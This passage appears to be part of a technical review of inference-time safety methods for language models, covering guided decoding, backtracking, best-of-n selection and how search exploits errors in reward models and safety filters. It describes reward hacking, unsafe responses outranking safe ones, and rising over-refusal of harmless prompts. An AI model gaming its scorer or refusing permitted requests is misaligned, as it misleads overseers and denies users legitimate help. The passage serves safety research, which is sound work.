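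ALIGNBEAM borrows the opening from a small, safety-trained model, called the anchor. At each of the first few steps, the software takes the anchor's 50 most probable tokens and looks up the same pieces of text in the specialist's vocabulary. It skips any that the specialist would split into several tokens. For each remaining token v, it mixes the two models' probabilities:

$$f(v) = \alpha\, p_{\text{anchor}}(v) + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{specialist}}(v)$$

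With α at 0.5, a token with probability 0.8 under the anchor and 0.1 under the specialist has a mixed probability of 0.45 before rescaling. The software starts three beams from the three tokens with the highest mixed probabilities and usually extends each beam to six tokens using the same mixing. The specialist then completes all three responses alone. A small language model rates them for harm from 1 to 5, and the software returns the safest.

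In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, the unaided model refused 17.5% of AdvBench requests. Starting several beams raised this to 30.4%, and mixing three tokens raised it to 92.7%. Across five models, ALIGNBEAM raised the average refusal rate on AdvBench from 38.1% to 91.5%. These refusal rates are based on stock phrases such as "I cannot", and they exaggerate the gain because some of the unaided models' answers were harmless gibberish. A trained harm classifier rated 66.5% of responses harmless without ALIGNBEAM and 97.2% with it.

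Choosing among continuations contributes less to safety than the mixing does. Without the judge, the system refused about as many harmful requests or slightly more, but its refusal rate on XSTest prompts also rose by 6.4 points. The judge mainly prevents unnecessary refusals. Even with the judge, ALIGNBEAM raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, from 11.0% to 22.3%.

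Beginning every response with a fixed prefix, a much simpler method, worked about as well. With the prefix, the same model refused 97.7% of AdvBench requests and 23.7% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, compared with 94.4% and 22.3% with ALIGNBEAM. The opening of a response evidently matters a great deal on these tests, and finding a good one may not require a search.

A model can still produce harmful text after a safe opening. With six mixed tokens, a maths model began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer, so Chawla and colleagues used 20 for that model. On WildJailbreak, whose longer prompts disguise the harmful request, the average refusal rate rose only from 19.5% to 21.0%. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small increase to harm that appears after the mixed tokens, where the specialist generates text without mixing.

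## What token-level search gains and loses over a long response

Token-level search covers the whole response, while ALIGNBEAM steers only the opening. On some prompts, token-level search finds a safe response with exponentially less work than sampling complete responses. But it relies on a separate prediction for every token, and the errors can add up over hundreds of tokens.

### Two kinds of coverage

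Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate the saving with a toy model that writes H tokens, each equally likely to be a, b or c. A response is unacceptable if it contains any c. It is therefore acceptable with probability $(2/3)^H$, and rejecting and resampling whole responses takes $1.5^H$ tries on average, or about 3,325 for 20 tokens and $4 \times 10^{17}$ for 100.

If the software has an exact value function, a prefix of h tokens has the value $(2/3)^{H-h}$ if it contains no c, and zero otherwise. The software draws each token and redraws whenever the token is c. This takes 1.5 draws per token on average, or 30 draws for a 20-token response. The finished responses also follow the target distribution exactly, because a and b have equal values and stay equally likely.

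These costs reflect two coverage coefficients. The sequence-level coefficient is the largest factor by which the target distribution raises the probability of any complete response, and the token-level coefficient is the same thing for any next token:

$$C_{\text{seq}} = \max_{y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}, \qquad C_{\text{tok}} = \max_{s,\,v} \frac{\pi^*(v \mid s)}{\pi(v \mid s)}$$

Here s is the prompt x plus any tokens already written, and v is a possible next token. A higher coefficient means worse coverage. The token-level coefficient is never larger than the sequence-level one, and the gap between them can grow exponentially with response length. In the toy model, the sequence-level coefficient is $1.5^H$ for a response of $H$ tokens, and the token-level coefficient is 1.5.

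How much this matters for safety depends on the prompt. If the target is the base model restricted to safe responses, the sequence-level coefficient is 1/p, where p is the chance that the base model answers safely. When p is one half, the coefficient is 2, whether the answer has 20 tokens or 2,000, and sampling whole responses works well. The exponential saving applies only to prompts that the base model almost never answers safely. The toy model is also an unusually easy case, because the harm is obvious as soon as c appears and a blocklist would be enough to prevent it.

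### How small errors add up

Suppose the value estimate is 10% too high whenever the latest token is *a*, and exact otherwise. Reweighting by this estimate raises the probability of *a* from 50% to 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. The expected surplus of *a*'s grows in proportion to the response length H, but the random variation in their number grows only in proportion to √H, so the bias is easier to notice in longer responses.

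Rohatgi and colleagues measure the distance from the target distribution by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They prove that, for an error of ε and a response of H tokens, this distance is at least of order ε√H until it approaches its maximum of 1. With a 10% error, the distance is about 0.19 for 100 tokens, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000.

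All these responses are still acceptable, since c has a value of zero and a 10% error leaves it at zero. But the errors make the output less faithful to the base model. Errors that let harm through also add up. If the estimate left c with a 1% chance at every step, about 63% of 100-token responses would contain at least one c.

A value filter with a fixed threshold of 0.5 has a different problem here. In a 20-token response, every prefix of 18 tokens or fewer has a value below 0.5, so the filter rejects every candidate up to the 18th token. If it then falls back on the candidate with the highest estimate, as value-filtered decoding does, the 10% error makes it choose *a* almost every time.

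An estimate can also be useless because it comes one token late. In a second example, the base model writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, while the target distribution gives each token a 73% chance of being 1. The estimate for each prefix is the correct value of the prefix one token shorter. Both candidates for the next token therefore get the same score, and the software still chooses 1 only half the time. The estimate is always within a factor of two of the correct value, but it reflects how good a token was only after the software can no longer change it.

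Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, bound the drift. They compare a prefix's score with the average score after one more step. If the two always agree to within a factor of 1 + ε, token-by-token guidance over H tokens ends up at most 2Hε from the target. With an error of 0.1% per step, the distance is at most 0.2 after 100 tokens, but after 500 the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing.

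They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that can only sample from the base model and query the scorer needs time of order $(1+\varepsilon)^{2H/3}$ to get reasonably close. For $H = 300$ steps, this is about 190 million when the error $\varepsilon$ is 10%, and about 2 when it is 1/300. So a scorer has to be more accurate per step for longer responses, unless something else limits how its errors combine.

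Consistency in the value estimate can limit errors over a long response. Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors don't grow with length if the estimate is the exact value function for some target other than the intended one. The ratio of a tuned model's probability for a prefix to the base model's has this property. A network trained to predict final scores usually doesn't, even if its individual predictions are good.

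### How beam search can fail with exact values

Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which beam search fails even though it keeps several prefixes and every value is exact. The base model again writes H evenly distributed 0s and 1s. A response gets a reward of 1 if its first token and its entire second half are 0. Any response that starts with 1 gets a tiny reward, $2^{1-H/2}$, and all others get 0.

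Throughout the first half, a prefix that starts with 1 has twice the value of one that starts with 0. Beam search ranks prefixes by value, so it keeps only those that start with 1 as long as there are enough of them to fill its beams. By the halfway point there are $2^{H/2-1}$ such prefixes. If the search has no more beams than that, it has discarded every prefix that could lead to the full reward. It therefore needs more than 512 beams for 20 tokens and more than 524,288 for 40.

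Sampling in proportion to value gets the full reward at least a third of the time, because it sometimes follows the lower-valued start. Rohatgi and colleagues give a similar example with a KL penalty, in which beam search always gets a reward of 0.5 and sampling averages about 0.67. These are worst cases, but beam search does better than sampling on other problems. Scoring each prefix by its best possible ending, as FaRMA does, would also fix both examples, but that score is hard to estimate.

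### A worked case of myopia

For example, when asked for help with a crime, a base model might start with token A, such as "Sure", with probability 0.9, and token B, such as "Sorry", with probability 0.1. If only 1% of the continuations of A are safe and all continuations of B are, then safe responses that start with A make up 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of all responses, and those that start with B make up 0.1. About 8% of safe responses (0.009/0.109) therefore start with A.

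| Method | Probability of starting with A |
|---|---|
| Base model | 90% |
| Filter that checks only the current prefix | 90% |
| Reject and resample whole responses | 8% |
| Token reweighting by the exact chance of a safe ending | 8% |
| Value filter with a threshold of 0.5 | 0% |

The prefix filter does not flag "Sure", so the token's probability stays at 90%. The filter then has to steer the response into the 1% of continuations that are safe. If it blocks every harmful token, the result is safe but probably strange, because the base model would hardly ever write it. The KL divergence from the base model is then at least 4.1, compared with 2.2 for the correct distribution over safe responses. If no possible next token passes the filter, the response cannot continue.

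Checking longer pieces of text doesn't remove the problem. In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) describe a method that checks each claim, roughly a sentence, as the base model finishes it. If a guard model flags the claim, the software deletes it and writes another, but keeps the claims already accepted. Kang and colleagues state a theorem that the output follows the base model's distribution restricted to acceptable responses, assuming a response with an unacceptable beginning stays unacceptable.

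The A/B case is a counterexample. A and B are opening claims that both pass the check. The assumption holds, but the software rewrites only the second claim, so 90% of its responses still start with A, when only 8% should. This error doesn't affect the paper's separate upper bound on risk, which comes from calibration data, but that bound counts anything the guard model passes as safe.

### Looking ahead

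One remedy is to generate part of the continuation before choosing a token. In the basic version, the software takes the base model's k most probable next tokens, continues each for d tokens, scores the results and keeps the token whose continuation scores highest. It generates k × d extra tokens for every token it keeps.

Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads*, reduce this cost with a small draft model:

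1. The draft model writes the next d tokens.
2. The base model checks them all in a single pass, and the software keeps those before the first token that the base model would not have chosen.
3. A reward model scores the text so far. If the score is high and the base model agreed with enough of the draft, the software accepts the kept tokens all at once.
4. If the base model disagreed with too much of the draft, it writes the next token itself, and the draft model continues from there to test the choice.
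5. If the score is still low, the software compares the base model's top k tokens, using the draft model to look ahead from each.

The table shows the share of responses to 2,000 HH-RLHF conversations that were harmless, using the fastest draft model for each base model. Costs are relative to greedy search.

| Base model | Greedy: harmless | Full lookahead: harmless | Full lookahead: cost | Speculative: harmless | Speculative: cost |
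|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 80.3% | 91.8% | 14.7× | 87.9% | 1.2× |
| Bloomz-7.1B | 72.1% | 87.6% | 14.0× | 82.2% | 4.1× |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 91.8% | 97.2% | 15.4× | 95.7% | 2.5× |

The speculative version keeps about two thirds of the safety improvement with a fraction of the compute. Nakshatri and colleagues estimated compute from the number of calls to each language model. They left out the reward model because they found its share negligible, which would not hold for a larger reward model. They measured only harmlessness on this task, so a vague answer counted as much as a useful one.

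Looking ahead helps with myopia only if the danger appears within d tokens. In the A/B case, a long enough continuation of A would very probably reveal the danger. But the software generates only one continuation per candidate, always taking the most probable token, and that is weak evidence about a candidate that leads to safe endings half the time.

### Backtracking as a random walk

The other remedy is to let the software delete tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, which treats the possible prefixes as a tree and wanders through it at random. At each step the software can add a token to the current prefix s or delete the last one, with these relative weights:

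$$\text{add } v:\ \pi(v \mid s)\,\hat V(s, v) \qquad\qquad \text{delete:}\ \hat V(s)$$

Here V̂ is the estimated value. Half the time the software does nothing, which ensures that the walk converges. The weights for adding a token are the same as in ordinary reweighting, and only the chance of deletion is new.

The walk corrects errors through the weights on its links. Each link between a prefix and its one-token extension has a weight equal to the base model's probability of the extended prefix times its estimated value, and the walk follows links in proportion to these weights. In the long run, it visits each prefix or finished response in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished response has only one link, whose weight is the response's probability under the base model times its final score. The finished responses therefore follow the target distribution however wrong the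 estimates for unfinished prefixes are, and those errors affect only how long the walk takes.

In the A/B case, suppose the estimate wrongly gives A a value of 0.8 instead of 0.01, and that the rest of the response is a single step. Ordinary reweighting would choose A 88% of the time and could not undo that choice. Under VGB, the weight for going back from A is 0.8 and the weight for going forward is 0.01, so the walk nearly always goes back. In the long run, 8% of the finished responses it visits start with A, which is the correct share.

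However, the walk is slow. With exact values, the weights for adding each possible next token sum to the weight for deleting the last one, so the walk goes back as often as it goes forward. For a response of H tokens, it needs on the order of H² steps, or 10,000 for 100 tokens before constants. It may also stop at an unfinished prefix and have to start again, which raises the total to about H³, although a modified version reduces this to H².

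VGB's guarantee requires estimates that stay within a constant factor of the true values, however long the response is. This doesn't contradict Zhu and Lu's lower bound, which limits only the error per step, because errors of 10% per step can multiply into a very large total error. VGB also needs an exact score for finished responses. A safety system has only a learned scorer, so VGB would reproduce its mistakes.

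Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for value estimates that are accurate only on average over responses from the target distribution. They also give an example in which no algorithm could succeed with an estimate that is accurate only on average over the base model's own responses. This is a problem for safety because developers usually train value functions on the base model's responses, and hardly any of those are safe on the prompts that most need search.

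None of the paper's experiments tested safety. On the a/b/c problem with a trained value function, VGB stayed closer to the target than token-level sampling did, and its advantage grew with length. On a bracket-completion task, neither of two block search methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety at any setting. When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for Python code, VGB matched the correct length distribution better (an error of 70 versus 92) but did about equally well on two other measures.

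In the experiment most relevant to token filtering, the model had to write 32-token sentences without the letter "e". The usual method is to block every token containing that letter, which guarantees that the letter never appears but can leave the sentence with no natural way to continue. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences to be more coherent than the blocklist's across a wide range of settings. VGB needed only a rough guess at how often the base model breaks the rule, rather than a trained value function.

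### Following many prefixes at once

VGB has to take its steps one after another, but Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, show that particle filtering can provide similar guarantees in parallel. The algorithm keeps N prefixes, called particles, and extends each by one token. It weights each prefix by its new estimated value divided by its old one. It then draws N prefixes at random according to these weights, so promising prefixes get copied and poor ones tend to disappear.

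Unlike beam search, this random selection keeps some lower-scoring prefixes. In the beam search example, about a third of the particles would start with 0, the first token of every response that earns the full reward.

If all the particles run in parallel, the time grows in proportion to H instead of H², but the number of particles is a problem. For the a/b/c model with 100 tokens and exact values, Golowich and colleagues' bound guarantees a distance of 0.1 from the target only with 1.5 million particles. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but they prove that the number must grow at least slowly with length for any such method that never uses later scores to revise earlier selections. Zhu and Lu suggest another correction, in which the model generates several complete responses with token-level guidance and an acceptance test determines whether each replaces the one before. Its time grows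 roughly with H³.

Golowich and colleagues also tested particle filtering on maths problems. With 32 particles, it was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of MATH500 problems. On ten problems, they varied how sharply the scorer separated good prefixes from bad ones, and the settings that fitted the target distribution worse often gave more correct answers. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong attempts but also lose some correct ones. The same could be true of safety, where a user needs one good safe answer rather than a representative sample. If so, distance from the target distribution may overstate the practical harm of accumulated errors.

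### Backtracking in safety experiments

Safety researchers have mostly tested simpler kinds of backtracking, which lack VGB's guarantee. In *RAIN* (2023), an early example, an unmodified model evaluates its own partial responses, and the software can rewind and search again.

In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) hold back the latest 40 tokens from the user while a guard model checks the text every 20 tokens. If the guard model flags the text, the software deletes those 40 tokens and tries again with a method that makes the new text safer, up to five times. They compared this with applying two such methods to every token: ARGS, and contrastive decoding, which lowers the scores of tokens favoured by an uncensored model. They also tried having the base model criticise its own answer and continue from the criticism.

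The tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and prompts from BeaverTails. Quality is the rate at which GPT-4o preferred the response to one of its own.

| Method | Harmful responses | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every token | 6.55% | 0.01% |
| Contrastive decoding after deletion | 4.57% | 49.63% |
| ARGS on every token | 11.59% | 53.12% |
| ARGS after deletion | 6.59% | 56.20% |
| Self-criticism after deletion | 4.53% | 55.95% |

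The unmodified model gave harmful responses 12.28% of the time. Deleting and retrying improved both safety and quality, most of all for contrastive decoding, which had ruined nearly every response when applied throughout. The retries probably account for much of the safety gain, and quality improved because most responses never triggered an intervention. The average wait with self-criticism was 57 tokens, including the initial 40. But the software can delete only what the user hasn't seen, so it can't undo a bad direction the response took 100 tokens earlier.

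Developers can also train the model to backtrack, though this is no longer search over an unmodified model. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) trains the model to produce, at most once per response, a reset token that discards everything before it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) train models to specify how many of the latest tokens to delete, so that they can remove a bad passage and keep the text before it. On harmful queries from the LMSYS chat dataset, this cut the rate of harmful outputs across five models from 24–28% to 1% or 2%, with almost no change in scores on knowledge and maths tests.

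When Sel and colleagues prevented one of the trained models from backtracking, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% before training. Most of the improvement therefore depends on deletion, although the test may exaggerate how much. Training rewards the model equally whether it successfully deletes a harmful passage or never writes one, so the model has little reason to avoid writing one in the first place.

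## How search exploits errors in the scorer

Backtracking can undo a bad choice only if the scorer scores it low, and scorers make mistakes. A response can get the top score because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, so picking the top-scoring response also tends to pick one that is heavily overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

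Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 16 scores is then about 2.5 points above average. Half of that apparent gain is better quality and half is overestimate. If the errors had twice the spread of the quality, four fifths of the apparent gain would be overestimate.

More search never lowers quality in this simple model, because quality keeps rising with the score, though more slowly. Quality can fall only if the scorer's errors are worse among the top-scoring responses than elsewhere.

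### When more search lowers quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested whether real scorers have this problem. The test required the true quality of a huge number of responses, which would have been too expensive to get from people, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges. Its "gold" scores determined the preferred response in each of 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from those preferences. Best-of-n then selected responses using one of the smaller models, and the gold score measured the quality of the selected responses.

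The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the learned score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the gold score followed the curve

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where a and b depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The decline is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If quality peaked at n = 32, under this formula it would not fall back to the base model's level until n reached about 60,000.

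Larger reward models and more preference data both improved the results, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the search may use, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

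$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Once K exceeds log M, the scorer doesn't contain enough information to make further search worthwhile. The formula also implies that the ceiling rises very slowly with more data. Ignoring the fitted constants, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It fitted the data well, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in many settings.

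Noisy labels can make best-of-n performance peak at ordinary values of n. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16 when a quarter of the labels were wrong, about the rate at which human annotators disagree.

### The hacking threshold and softer selection

Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the amount of search beyond which the average true reward falls, even though the learned score and the KL divergence keep rising. They prove that, as n grows, the average true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They call this theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it doesn't show that hacking is inevitable, because it also allows the true reward to rise indefinitely, fall from the start, or fall and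 then recover. It does imply that once the true reward has risen and clearly begun to fall, increasing n further won't raise it again.

The HedgeTune algorithm finds the threshold from a set of responses that have both a learned score and a trusted one. Because calibration happens only once, the trusted score might come from a model too slow to run on every response. The resulting threshold is an average over the calibration prompts, so an unusual prompt may have a much lower one.

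A developer can also make the selection less strict with soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the response's reward. In the earlier sink example, three responses passed the filter: using a plunger (reward 1.6), cleaning the pipe (1.2) and calling a plumber (0.3). With β at 1, soft best-of-n returns them 51%, 35% and 14% of the time. With β at 0.2, the plunger's share rises to 88%. As β approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n.

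Soft best-of-n has two settings to tune, n and β, while Khalaf and colleagues' method, best-of-Poisson, has only one. It runs best-of-n with n set to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution, and comes very close to the tilted distribution when the scores are spread evenly.

One experiment took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relationship between learned and true reward among the highest-scoring few percent. Even when only the top 5% were affected, well-tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. Another experiment used small reward models trained on a gold model's preferences, in some cases with a quarter of the labels flipped. Where best-of-n peaked and then declined, soft selection stayed at the peak. Some reward models were so poor that not selecting at all worked best.

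### Is best-of-n a sound method?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n can fall well short of the best possible method. They measure a method's performance by the average true reward of the responses it returns, and a scorer's accuracy by ε, its root-mean-square error on the base model's responses.

Even when ε is small, the scorer can make large errors on rare responses. If the base model writes a response once in n times, the scorer can overrate it by ε√n without increasing ε, and best-of-n has about a 63% chance of drawing that response at least once. With ε at 0.05 and n at 100, the scorer can overrate the response by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

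Leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues' bound on the shortfall in true reward is

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

Here C measures how much more probable the good responses are under the target distribution than under the base model, on average. More samples make the first term smaller and the second larger. Even with the ideal n, the shortfall can be of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method achieves a shortfall of order $\varepsilon$ when coverage is good. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, these shortfalls are about 0.01 and 0.001.

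Their alternative, called inference-time pessimism, makes a response's probability rise in a straight line with its score:

$$\pi'(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

The software uses a batch of samples to estimate the λ that makes the probabilities add up to one. It then accepts or rejects responses at random according to their weights. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, a response can become at most 11 times as likely as under the base model, whereas the exponential weights of the tilted distribution could make it up to 22,000 times as likely. The 11-fold cap limits the damage from any single overestimate, and the method's guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows.

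In the experiments, pessimism outperformed best-of-n mainly when the scorer was weak. On grade-school maths problems with 8,192 samples, best-of-n using the weakest reward model reduced Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 5.6%, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured pessimism, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for it but kept n fixed for best-of-n.

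Sriraman and Block use different measures from that paper, which Block also worked on, and conclude that well-tuned best-of-n is near-optimal. They judge a method by how often its response beats an ordinary one (its win rate) and a scorer by how often it misorders two ordinary responses. They argue that these measures are closer to practice because reward models learn from comparisons and people rarely assign a response a true numerical reward.

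The two results are compatible because a win rate doesn't measure how bad a loss is. Suppose best-of-n gives better advice than usual about a blocked sink 98 times out of 100 and recommends a toxic mixture of cleaners the other two times. Its win rate is 98%, but its average true reward could be very low if the reward reflected the danger. Huang and colleagues' proof depends on rare responses with large errors, which hardly affect a win rate.

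If the true score has only two values, safe and unsafe, most of the disagreement disappears because average reward and win rate then measure essentially the same thing. In that case, Huang and colleagues also find best-of-n near-optimal. Their analysis is more relevant to a developer who cares how severe the harm is.

According to both papers, best-of-n becomes open to reward hacking when n is too large. Sriraman and Block's bound on the damage grows roughly in proportion to n times the scorer's rate of misordering, so if the scorer misorders 1% of pairs, the bound offers little assurance by n = 100. They propose drawing n responses and returning a random one from the top 1/M by score. With n = 320 and M = 16, the software picks at random from the 20 highest-scoring responses. This is about as selective as best-of-16, and drawing more samples doesn't make it more selective. But the developer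 still has to choose M, and the method uses 20 times as many samples as best-of-16 for a similar result. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice unless a developer needs performance that never falls as n grows.

Another option is to combine several scorers, so that a bad response gets a high score only if all of them overrate it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, and that running several reward models takes a lot of compute. The paper instead proposes a form of pessimism that uses only one reward model.

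### Contamination: unsafe responses that pass the filter

Constrained best-of-n relies on two scorers, a learned safety filter and a reward model, and Wachi and colleagues study how the scorers' errors combine. They call it safety hacking when the method selects an unsafe response that passes the filter.

In the first stage, called contamination, some unsafe responses get through the filter. Its severity depends on the base model as well as the filter. Suppose 90% of the samples for a prompt are unsafe, and the filter passes 5% of those and 95% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 samples, it accepts 45 unsafe responses and 95 safe ones, so 32% of the accepted responses are unsafe. The table repeats the calculation for other prompts and for a filter that makes a tenth as many of these mistakes.

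| Unsafe share of samples | Unsafe share of accepted responses, if 5% of unsafe ones pass | If 0.5% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 32% | 4.5% |
| 99% | 84% | 34% |

A filter can therefore do very well on a balanced test set and still fail on the prompts where filtering matters most. If the software picked at random among the accepted responses, 32% of its picks would be unsafe on average, however many samples it drew.

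### Amplification: the ranking step prefers them

Constrained best-of-n doesn't pick at random, however. If the reward model tends to give the unsafe responses higher scores, selection amplifies the contamination.

What matters is which group has more of the very highest scores. Let $\Psi_A(t)$ be the chance that a single sample is safe, passes the filter and has a reward above t, and let $\Psi_B(t)$ be the same chance for an unsafe sample. The software is certain to return an unsafe response if at least one unsafe sample that passes scores above t and no safe one does. Among n samples, the probability of this is

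$$(1-\Psi_A(t))^n - (1-\Psi_A(t)-\Psi_B(t))^n$$

If 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter, and outscore every possible safe response, the formula gives a 63% chance that the search selects an unsafe response for n = 100 and a 99% chance for n = 500.

Safety hacking can become almost certain even if unsafe responses don't outscore every safe one. Wachi and colleagues prove that its probability approaches 100% as the number of samples n grows if a score threshold t can rise with n so that the expected number of safe samples above it shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones above it grows without limit. This requirement, called the tail condition, holds, for example, if the reward model's errors follow bell curves with a wider spread for unsafe responses than for safe ones, however rare the unsafe ones are.

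Search can exploit scorers even when their average error is small. Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which only a fraction ε of samples are unsafe, and the average errors of both scorers shrink towards zero as ε does. The chance of returning an unsafe response is still $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With ε at one in a thousand, this is 1.6% for n = 16 and 95% for n = 3,000, so keeping n modest limits the risk.

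They demonstrate the effect in a toy problem. Each draw has a 39% chance of being a safe response that passes the filter, a 1% chance of being an unsafe one that passes and a 60% chance of being rejected. The safe response has the higher true reward, 0.8 against 0.2, but the reward model's errors have five times the spread on the unsafe one. Between n = 1 and n = 8,192, the rate of safety hacking rose from 2.3% to 99.96%. With equal spreads, it fell to zero by n = 32. So a large n does harm only when the errors favour the unsafe responses.

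The experiment with language models used 714 harmful prompts and 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A separate classifier from the HarmBench test suite judged whether the selected responses were unsafe. Wachi and colleagues compared two reward models, Beaver from *Safe RLHF* and the newer Skywork, on the same filtered responses. They divided the failures at n = 256 into cases where every accepted response was unsafe and cases where an unsafe response outranked a safe one.

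| Reward model | Unsafe at n = 1 | Unsafe at n = 256 | No safe response to choose | Unsafe response outranked a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

More search made the system less safe with one reward model and safer with the other. The filter and the responses were the same, so the difference comes entirely from the ranking. This is probably because Beaver learned only from judgements of helpfulness, and a thorough answer to a harmful request is more helpful than a vague one. Many developers would likewise use one model for safety and another for helpfulness.

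The increase with Beaver is far smaller than in the toy problem, and it depends on the HarmBench classifier being right. When Wachi and colleagues replaced the filter with ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, the rate rose only from 12.1% to 14.8%. But the failures at n = 1 occurred because the software had no safe alternative, while in nearly all the failures at n = 256 it had one and ranked the unsafe response higher.

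### Limiting how far selection can move

Wachi and colleagues' remedy is constrained pessimistic sampling. It clips extreme rewards to a fixed range, so no response can gain an unlimited advantage, and then applies Huang and colleagues' linear weights to the responses that pass the filter.

Their guarantee covers any method that stays close to the filtered distribution. If κ is the unsafe share of the accepted responses, the chance of returning an unsafe one is at most

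$$\kappa + \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

Here C measures how strongly the method concentrates on particular responses. It is 1 for a random choice and roughly n/2 for ordinary best-of-n over accepted responses that rarely repeat. Under pessimistic sampling, it doesn't grow with n. In the toy problem, pessimistic sampling with β at 1 kept the rate of safety hacking between 1.5% and 2.4% for every n.

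The method can't remove contamination because it can't distinguish unsafe accepted responses from safe ones. Even when C is 1, the chance of returning an unsafe response is κ, which is 32% in the earlier example. Lowering κ requires a better filter or a base model that generates fewer unsafe responses.

Limiting selection can also make a system less safe. With Skywork at n = 256, pessimistic sampling returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-n. Skywork usually ranked safe responses higher, so weakening the preference for its top choices lost some of the safety benefit. Pessimism is useful as protection against a bad reward model but unnecessary with a good one.

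### Warning signs as n grows

A developer can check for these problems before deployment by sampling many responses to each test prompt, having an independent judge label them, and simulating selection at many values of n. Wachi and colleagues did this with 256 responses per prompt, shuffled into 100 random orders. The judge must not be one of the scorers used for selection, because it would repeat the same mistakes.

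The clearest sign that search is exploiting errors in the scorer is a learned score that keeps rising while the judge's rating levels off or falls. In Wachi and colleagues' main experiment, Beaver's rewards rose with n, but ratings from GPT-5 mini, which penalised both unsafe and useless answers, got worse.

Average quality can hide a safety problem, so the developer should also compare the selected responses with random picks from those that passed the filter. The random picks estimate the share of passing responses that are unsafe. If the selected responses are unsafe more often, and the gap widens with n, the ranking step is increasing that share.

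The right fix depends on why the search failed. Drawing more samples may help if no safe response passed the filter. If an unsafe response outranked a safe one, more samples may make the problem worse, and the developer should try another reward model or fewer samples.

The developer can get an earlier warning by counting how many safe and unsafe accepted responses score above a high reward threshold. If mostly unsafe ones remain as the threshold rises, a larger n will probably favour them. A good result at n = 256 doesn't guarantee safety at n = 10,000, because the rarest and most overrated responses may not appear in the test pool.

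### Does token-level search exploit scorers more?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used the same safety scorer and an independent judge of harm to compare how much token-level and sequence-level search exploit the scorer's errors. Wachi and colleagues' theory applies only to complete responses drawn independently, so it doesn't cover beam search or other stepwise methods. They suggest that methods which repeatedly steer towards high scores may amplify filter errors more, but they didn't test this.

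There are good reasons to suspect that token-level search exploits scorer errors more than best-of-n does. Best-of-16 scores 16 responses, while a search that compares ten tokens at each of 500 steps scores 5,000 prefixes, so there are many more chances for a scoring error. These counts exaggerate the difference, because neighbouring prefixes share most of their text and probably most of their errors. But token-level search, like block search, also has a much weaker limit on how far selection can shift the model's output probabilities. Choosing the best of ten sampled tokens at each step can make a piece of text up to a million times as likely after six steps.

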